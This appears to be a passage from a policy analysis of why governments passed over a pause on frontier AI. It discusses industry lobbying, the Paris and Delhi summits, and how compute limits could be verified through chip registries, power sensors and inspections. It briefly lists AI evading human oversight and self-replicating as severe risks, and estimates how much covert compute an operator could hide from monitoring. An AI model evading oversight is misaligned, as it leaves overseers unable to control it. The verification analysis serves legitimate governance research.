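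Leading the Future also came too late to explain why Congress neglected a pause in 2023 and 2024. But Andreessen Horowitz had announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The announcement could therefore have influenced politicians two years before the firm's founders paid for any advertisements.

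Part of the money is also hard to trace. In April 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found $80.8 million in the filings of Leading the Future's super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

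### Who supplied the China argument

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and that in AI those people often work for the dominant companies. Companies used this position to argue that regulation would help China.

Technology executives were warning about Chinese competition in AI well before 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In April 2023 Schmidt opposed the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute, saying it would simply benefit China. That June, Marc Andreessen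 wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it.

Altman gave senators other reasons to reject a pause. Asked about the letter at a hearing on 16 May 2023, he said that it framed the problem wrongly and that audits and safety standards mattered more. He added that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. He also proposed an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licenses. His proposal offered senators an alternative to a pause four months before any scaling policy existed.

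The China argument became more prominent later. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House, which was then preparing its AI strategy, that the American lead over China was narrowing, and asked for relief from state laws. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the winner of the race with China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), companies also told politicians that state rules would give China an edge. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, catalogued 249 instances of capture and found that the most common justifications included the national interest and the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

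None of this proves that companies gave officials the idea. The controls on chip exports suggest that officials did not simply believe what the industry told them, and companies may have picked the argument because officials already accepted it. Comparing OpenAI's submission with the AI Action Plan that the White House published four months later could help show who influenced whom. OpenAI probably influenced the plan's case for racing if the plan repeated claims or figures from the submission that officials had not used before. If officials had used them for years, OpenAI was probably repeating what officials already said.

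### Opposing a pause that nobody proposes

All the laws in these cases were far milder than a pause. OpenAI objected to transparency and human oversight requirements, Mistral and Aleph Alpha to duties for foundation models, and the opponents of SB 1047 to safety plans and liability. A company that fights such rules would presumably fight a pause harder. These cases show what companies would have wanted and how they might have pursued it, but not that a company talked any government out of a pause it was considering.

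The companies also lost some of these fights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies and investors had pushed for such a bar. The vote shows that the industry does not have a veto over AI policy. But stopping a new proposal is usually easier than passing one, and a pause would need the support of people who had never voted for anything like it.

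A defender of the lobbying explanation can reply that companies do not need to lobby against an option that nobody has proposed. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) describes a similar case, comparing two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had said little about the issue, and argued that its reputation for power had been enough to keep people from raising the issue.

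If silence counts as evidence of influence, no record could count against the lobbying explanation. Crenson avoided this problem by comparing Gary with a similar city where no single company dominated. The equivalent for AI is to compare governments that host frontier developers with those that don't. Most of the 27 nations that agreed at Seoul to work on risk thresholds had no frontier developer to protect, yet the agreement did not include a halt. This is some evidence against the idea that companies' power at home explains why governments neglected a pause, although a small country may want investment from American companies or think that proposing a halt would be pointless.

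The reply is also weaker for 2026 than for earlier years, because legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. American lobbying reports must name the bills a company lobbies on. If companies lobbied against the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, it should appear in their quarterly reports, though a separate source would have to show which side they took. If the bill never appears, the companies either thought it had no chance or left the lobbying to trade associations.

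### Scaling policies as lobbying

Experts told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 were a form of agenda-setting. One said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. On this reading, the scaling-policy explanation is a special case of the lobbying explanation, and citing a minister's praise for scaling policies in support of both would count the same evidence twice. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

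The two explanations still differ, because the lobbying explanation requires companies to have used the policies to get weaker rules, while the scaling-policy explanation requires only that officials treated them as a substitute for a pause, whatever the companies intended. A letter in which a company cited its scaling policy as a reason to reject a binding rule would support both. OpenAI's 2022 white paper makes a similar argument, but it predates the policies and concerns a different rule.

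### Companies that ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments to slow AI down. Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as the largest companies' attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By 21 September, four developers faced a lawsuit accusing them of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

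If opposition from the leading developers had been the main obstacle to a pause, officials should have become much more willing to consider one when those developers changed their position. The administration's refusal therefore counts against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, in which the government does what the leading developers want. It counts less against a version in which investors, chipmakers and other developers also matter. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders were paying for campaigns against candidates who might slow AI. OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to those campaigns while its chief executive was asking for restraint, so an official could reasonably have wondered which of them spoke for the company.

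The broader version could explain any outcome, because some part of the industry will always be on the winning side. Its defenders need to say in advance whose opposition mattered and how it reached officials. One possible route is the charge of "moat-digging", which the administration may have taken from companies that were already accusing others of regulatory capture in 2023. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen Horowitz among these companies and doubt the sincerity of some of the accusations. But economists have argued since the 1970s that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors, so officials could also have come up with the charge themselves.

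## The Paris summit of February 2025: cause or symptom

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the director of the White House science office said that Vice President Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" at France's AI Action Summit in Paris a year earlier (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also wrote that Paris began a shift in priorities from governance to commerce.

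The Paris summit might have caused governments to pass over a pause. It might only have been a symptom of causes already at work, such as growth priorities and rivalry with China. Or it might have prolonged the neglect by removing a forum where governments could have raised the idea of a pause.

### What changed in Paris

Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract money, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion total for AI across Europe.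 Macron still defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

In his speech on 11 February, published as *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a supporter's account, interpreted the speech as rejecting attempts at earlier summits to slow or even pause AI. If that interpretation is right, Vance dismissed a pause without assessing it, and his position was not very settled, since three months later he told Douthat that he did not know whether the US government could pause.

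Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security.

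The statement contained no limit on frontier AI, so neither government was refusing one. The Future of Life Institute also urged countries not to sign, because it found the text vague and unambitious.

Governments also missed a deadline they had set at Seoul. Ministers there agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. The ministers had called their timetable an "ambition", so missing it didn't break a promise. But states would need such thresholds to agree on a conditional pause, so the missed deadline probably hurt the prospects of a pause more than the refusals to sign did.

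### Severe risk in the summit texts

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Seoul ministers were more specific about which abilities would be dangerous. The Paris signatories named no severe risk, and neither did the governments that endorsed the Delhi declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

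| Text | Severe risks named | Thresholds | Support from the US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | None | All three |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight, including by self-replication | A plan to identify them | US and UK |
| Paris, February 2025 | None (the only risks named are to "information integrity") | None | China |
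| Delhi, February 2026 | None (the word "risk" does not appear) | None | All three |

None of the four texts mentions a halt to development.

Much of the change between Seoul and Paris happened within the same governments. Of the 27 countries whose ministers recognized severe risks at Seoul, 21 signed the Paris statement nine months later. They had evidence available. The first International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts after governments backed the idea at Bletchley, came out a week before the summit and covered the possibility that AI could permanently escape human control. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, complained that the organizers had pushed the report into one of many side events.

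Some of the change came before Paris, though. The governments at Bletchley had expected further "AI Safety Summits", but South Korea and Britain called the next one the AI Seoul Summit. In the Seoul declaration, leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. The United States under President Biden and Britain under Rishi Sunak both signed it. Governments that had made safety a priority had therefore agreed to drop the word from the title nine months before Vance remarked on the change.

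### Paris as the cause

The Paris summit took place in February 2025, so it cannot explain why governments passed over a pause in 2023 and 2024. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week after the Bletchley summit, lists the summit's five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organizations, joint research, and a showcase of AI's benefits. The statement does not include a pause among the objectives or the results, although attendees thought the risk of losing control of AI was particularly pressing.

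Vance's speech cannot be the reason severe risk was left out of the summit statement, because the text was finished a week earlier. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission discussed drafts with member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. The summit could still have caused the neglect that came after it.

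Expected American objections might explain why the summit's declaration left out severe risks. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, six days after the first draft of 14 January. If that draft included severe risks and later ones did not, negotiators may have cut them in the hope of an American signature. If the first draft already left them out, the organizers' own priorities are a better explanation. A researcher could settle this by comparing the drafts.

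### Paris as a symptom

The timing fits better if the Paris summit was a symptom of causes already at work. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), which Mark Scott wrote as the summit ended, linked the shift away from safety to new leadership in Washington and Brussels and to other countries' hopes for growth. All of these predate the summit. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in his first week back in office, and four weeks before the summit Britain had published an AI plan that did not mention a pause. In Paris, Macron promised that Europe would simplify its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", which suggests that he thought he was following a change rather than starting one.

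What leaders said in Paris is also some evidence against the scaling-policy explanation. Macron, von der Leyen and Vance talked about investment, growth and leadership in AI, and said little about the companies' safety frameworks. Officials who saw those frameworks as an adequate substitute for a pause had good reason to promote them, and many of the companies that made commitments at Seoul had kept them by then. Yet CSIS reported that no company presented its framework at the summit, and the signatories of the summit statement only "note the voluntary commitments". Wildeford observed that work on improving such commitments, a main theme at Bletchley and Seoul, was missing altogether.

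Governments thus lost interest in the frameworks and in severe risk at about the same time. If the frameworks had kept a pause off the agenda, a government that stopped caring about them should have become slightly more open to a pause, or at least have needed another reason to ignore it. A defender of the scaling-policy explanation could answer that officials stopped discussing the frameworks because they thought the companies were already managing the problem. The statement's brief reference to the commitments is also consistent with that answer.

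### Paris as the loss of a forum

Anyone who sets a threshold for severe risk has to decide what a developer must do on reaching it, and stopping is one obvious answer. If governments had brought proposals to Paris as the Seoul ministers intended, officials would have had to write papers on that question, and some might have examined a halt. France chose other topics for the summit, so officials no longer had this reason to write them.

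Even with a different agenda in Paris, the chance that governments would have examined a pause was probably small, though not zero. The Seoul ministers defined severe risk as risk "absent appropriate mitigations", wording that leads more naturally to a discussion of safeguards than to one of stopping. China had not joined their statement, so a threshold agreed among them would have left out one of the two countries that a joint pause most needs. From January 2025, any proposal also needed the consent of an American administration whose position, as Kratsios put it in Delhi, is "We totally reject global governance of AI."

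Knowing whether anyone drafted the proposals, and when work on them stopped, would help identify the cause. The French choice of agenda is the likely reason if work stopped in the summer or autumn of 2024, while Biden was still president, and the change of government in Washington is the likely reason if it stopped in January 2025.

The summits also continued after Paris. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, but India held the next one and Switzerland will host another in Geneva in 2027. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. A government that wanted to propose a pause still had places to do it, but no longer had an agenda item under which the proposal would naturally come up.

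### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. People who think Paris changed governments' priorities can cite this as an early effect, and the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, has growth in its title. But Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start.

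The government made a limited change to the institute's remit, dropping the topics least relevant to a pause and keeping the most relevant one, loss of control. In November 2023 ministers had given the institute a remit that ran from social harms, including bias and misinformation, to loss of control. The renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore them.

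The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still convenes an international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

### Delhi

The Delhi summit produced little on severe risk. Its declaration, supported by 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and its paragraph on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". AI companies voluntarily committed there to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that these never reached the official outcome.

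One would expect that whether Paris had set a lasting pattern or the same pressures had continued for another year. Kratsios, who wanted safety off the agenda, welcomed the progression from safety to action to impact in the summits' names, but he was not sure the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He also complained that UN discussions of AI governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

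The Delhi declaration also casts doubt on Britain's stated reason for refusing the Paris statement. Downing Street insisted in February 2025 that the refusal "isn't about the US", and in July a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the complaint about national security and global governance in nearly the same words. Yet a year after Paris, Britain endorsed the Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance and mentions national security only to say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. One difference was that the United States signed this time, perhaps because, as Brookings suggests, it can accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

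Two decisions are a small sample, and Britain may have had diplomatic reasons to support India. But the pattern is more consistent with a government that takes account of Washington's position than with one that holds out for stronger language on security. Papers showing that British negotiators asked for such language in January 2025, before they knew what the Americans would do, would support the official account.

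### A shift that did not last

In the week of the summit, Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, predicted that the new mood would pass. "Sweeping changes in consensus rarely last," he wrote, adding that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022. He compared these swings to those over COVID, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted that society would change forever. He expected the consensus to be quite different in 2026, but thought the summit in India would probably repeat the omissions of the one in Paris.

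Both of Wildeford's predictions were right. The Delhi summit left out severe risk in February 2026, but by the autumn safety was again a high-level political issue. The British AI minister made a statement on the summer's incidents, the developers asked for a slowdown, and Burnham called for human control. Still, a prediction that opinion will change can easily come true, and Wildeford did not say what would change it. The incidents with AI agents and the companies' new position seem more likely to have changed it than anything governments did at the summits.

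Members of Parliament, company heads and ministers all raised the danger again without a summit, which counts against the claim that Paris prolonged the neglect by removing a forum. Even with Alex Sobel's bill before it, the British government published no analysis of a ban, so something other than the lack of an occasion was keeping ministers from examining the idea.

A bill in one parliament is an imperfect test, because the Seoul process might have led to an agreement between states, which a British statute cannot create. The 2027 summit in Geneva could be a better test. If Switzerland puts thresholds for severe risk back on the agenda and governments still do not discuss what should happen when a model crosses them, the choice of topics in Paris will look much less important.

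## Doubt that a pause could be verified

In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko judged a moratorium unenforceable, and Lord Markham thought superintelligent AI would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons. Their objection would apply to any agreement that governments reached in Geneva. The general argument has two premises: no state will stop developing frontier AI unless it can check that the others have stopped, and nobody can check AI development.

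Doubt about verification is an objection only to an international pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that a government may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies without new technology, by threatening legal action. An official who rejects a national pause needs another reason, such as what the country would lose by pausing alone.

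### What an inspector would have to see

Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, a data center to house them, weeks or months of computation, and research on algorithms. The computation is large enough to notice. A run of 10^26 operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about 290 days. With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as 10,000 American homes. Algorithmic research is much harder to see, because a new idea can be stored on a laptop, even if testing it takes some computing power.

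Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore proposed to account for chips. Data and algorithms take up too little space to track, and electricity has too many other uses. Under their scheme, each owner of a large cluster of chips declares what it owns and what it does with it. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
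2. It complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center.

A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest check. A 95% chance of catching a false declaration helps little if inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a secret data center.

The difficulty also depends on what the pause allows. The 2023 letter would have let companies keep running their existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use on the same chips. Shutting data centers down would be easier to verify, since inspectors would mainly need to check that the machines were off. But it would cost far more, because companies could not keep selling their existing models. IFP thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need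 intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutdowns.

### Registries, inspections and sensors

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each advanced chip, later owners would report where they keep it and when they sell or scrap it, and inspectors would check that a random sample of chips is where the owners say. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for rogue data centers, which are hard to detect. But if the world had ten million advanced chips and the registry lost track of even 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete the run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

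Inspectors who visit a data center can count the chips and see whether they are running, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that only the code and data differ. Inspectors therefore need some record of the computation.

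Electricity use offers one way to check what a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier was 97% accurate at distinguishing AI training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work, even for models that were not in its training data. The measurement does not need the operator's cooperation and is harder for the operator to fake than the chip's own usage reports.

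The method may not catch an operator who cheats, even if it is highly accurate on ordinary workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for classifiers in cooperative data centers, but notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

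In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered an operator who deliberately cheats. Using measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, they calculated how much hidden computation would still be consistent with the power readings. In the worst case it was 116% of the machines' declared capacity, so the readings ruled out almost nothing. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

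In a data center with 100,000 of the chips in the example, 41% of capacity could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 71 days, while 5.9% would take about 490 days. Power readings could therefore help enforce a six-month pause, but only as part of a system that also lets inspectors repeat the work.

Inspectors could use network taps to copy the data that passes between chips, so that a trusted computer can later rerun a sample and check that it gives the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a tap that would sit at the edge of a cluster and record all traffic. The paper leaves undeclared chips to other methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware company that builds these tools, describes a pilot that uses taps and recomputation on one rack of H200s. Amodo has an interest in the tools'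 success, but its pilot shows that the work has moved beyond paper designs.

### Devices built into chips, and whistleblowers

Shavit published the best-known early verification design in March 2023, the month of the Future of Life Institute's letter. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would check that repeating the recorded run would produce the weights in the snapshot. If no record could account for a snapshot, the developer would have done something it had not declared.

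If the snapshots are genuine and the registry is complete, Shavit's design makes inspection practical because inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a developer owns a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

Shavit doubted that either condition held in 2023. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even locate them. The design also could not stop someone from copying a trained model. Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve rather than a system ready for use.

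Some of the necessary features now exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing more than the result. An inspector could test a model this way without being able to steal it. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a state that distrusts a chip's manufacturer would have little reason to trust the chip's security features.

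Using whistleblowers to detect violations requires no new hardware. A treaty could require each state to let employees report violations confidentially, and inspectors could interview staff. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. Automation could weaken this method, because a developer whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer human accomplices.

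Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, conducted 18 interviews with experts, and found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence could give some assurance sooner. The claim that nobody can check AI development is therefore too strong, though in 2026 nobody could check a targeted pause with the confidence a suspicious rival would want.

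### How long a compute limit lasts

As algorithms improve, a compute cap becomes less restrictive and a forbidden training run becomes easier to hide. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI uses a similar framework, comparing the capabilities of frontier models with their training compute to distinguish gains due to better software from gains due to more compute. At a sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year.

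| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 days | 46 |

After three years, six servers with eight chips each would be enough for a secret run, and they would fit in a single room. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, so a secret run could fall below that scale within two years. They accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They think verification should provide time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses. Governments could extend that time by restricting chip production or large experiments on algorithms.

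The problem is much smaller for a short pause. At a sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for the run falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so the run would still occupy 10,000 chips for 118 days. An official could reasonably think a six-month pause feasible while believing that an indefinite one couldn't be verified.

The example starts from a limit of 10^26 operations, which now looks too high. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A pause that banned only runs above the limit from the start of 2026 would have let Anthropic train most of that year's models.

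*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called the disclosure really bad news for the majority of proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If they did, a limit of 10^26 would still have stopped those models, but not the ones just behind them.

Regulators can respond by lowering the limit. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and had since June 2026 recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. He thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. A pause with a limit of 10^25 would require inspecting any cluster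 that could run 1,000 of the example's chips for 290 days, along with many users who are not developing frontier AI.

The limit would also have to keep falling, perhaps by more than a factor of six each year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' errors in predicting a fixed collection of text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Extra compute could explain part of this acceleration. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by stopping large experiments, but automated research could speed it up.

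Governments could base limits on a model's prediction error, or loss, instead of its compute, so that better algorithms would not create a loophole. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies use loss to set common limits. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Whichever measure governments chose, they would need to know how much each developer's methods had improved. Companies usually keep this secret from competitors, and a state would be even more reluctant to show it to a rival's inspectors.

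### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) built their theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* around this reluctance. Rival states could save a great deal by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which inspections can relieve. But Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections also expose weaknesses and secrets that the other side can use in a war or an arms race. An agreement needs enough transparency to reassure one state without endangering the other, and sometimes no amount of inspection does both.

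In their model, one state decides in each period whether to arm in secret. An agreement without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is the cheating state's gain from becoming armed, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ discounts future payoffs.

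Suppose S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 39%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the necessary chance of detection rises to 93%. Progress in algorithms would have a similar effect on an AI pause, because a cheat could finish a secret training run sooner, and the smaller run would be harder to detect.

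Inspections make violations easier to detect but may tempt the inspecting state to exploit what it learns. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had no forbidden weapons to hide. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and inspections of his palaces would have revealed how his guards protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of forbidden weapons.

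Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They did not limit air forces, because a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have told whether a factory was making bombers, but Britain feared that they would also discover how weak its defenses had become.

The same data center chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. An inspector with enough access to recognize forbidden training might also be able to steal the model or the algorithms behind it. The conflict between transparency and security therefore looks severe for AI.

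Negotiators have overcome doubts about verification before. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on inspections for intermediate-range missiles, partly because both sides feared exposing military secrets. A few years later they settled on regular access to one production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty followed in 1987. Confidential Computing would likewise allow inspectors to check AI models without exposing their secrets if it revealed only whether a model had passed a test.

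Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the conflict. A neutral organization could carry out the inspections, although the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensors could let states monitor each other from outside, as satellites did for the nuclear arms agreements of 1972. Open societies are also easier to watch, which puts the United States at a disadvantage against China and gives it more to gain from mutual inspections. Vaynman's later work finds that leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A government that considered a pause impossible might therefore have to reconsider after a change of leaders in either country.

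### Two treaties without inspectors

States can agree to stop an activity without inspecting each other. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no inspection regime. Inspections were hardly needed, because each side could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections that a ban on underground tests would require, so they left those tests legal.

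The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It also had no inspection regime, but in this case outsiders had little chance of detecting a violation. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its program. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the program's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989.

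The convention shows that governments will sometimes accept a ban they cannot verify, and also why they might regret it. The United States took a limited risk, because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance could not tolerate cheating as easily, but one that sees AI mainly as a source of exports and growth could accept more uncertainty, because it could recover if another country cheated.

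States could follow the example of the test ban by banning the AI development they can detect and leaving the rest legal. Very large training runs are easier to detect than small ones, just as tests in the atmosphere were easier to detect than tests underground. But underground testing let both countries continue developing nuclear weapons. A ban on large runs would similarly slow frontier AI without stopping it, because companies could still improve their algorithms.

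NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to act on violations even when it detects them, because it wants to preserve the agreement. If so, better sensors would not be enough. Governments would also need to decide in advance how to respond, for example by resuming their own training or cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

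### Did the doubt influence governments?

Governments seldom said that they passed over a pause because they doubted it could be verified. Peers raised this doubt in January 2026, but Baroness Lloyd did not mention it in her reply for the British government. In his answer to Douthat, Vance did not discuss whether the United States could check that China had stopped. The White House's AI Action Plan did not discuss a pause, and so did not discuss verifying one. Doubt about verification may have influenced these officials privately, but the public record contains little evidence that it was either their motive or their excuse.

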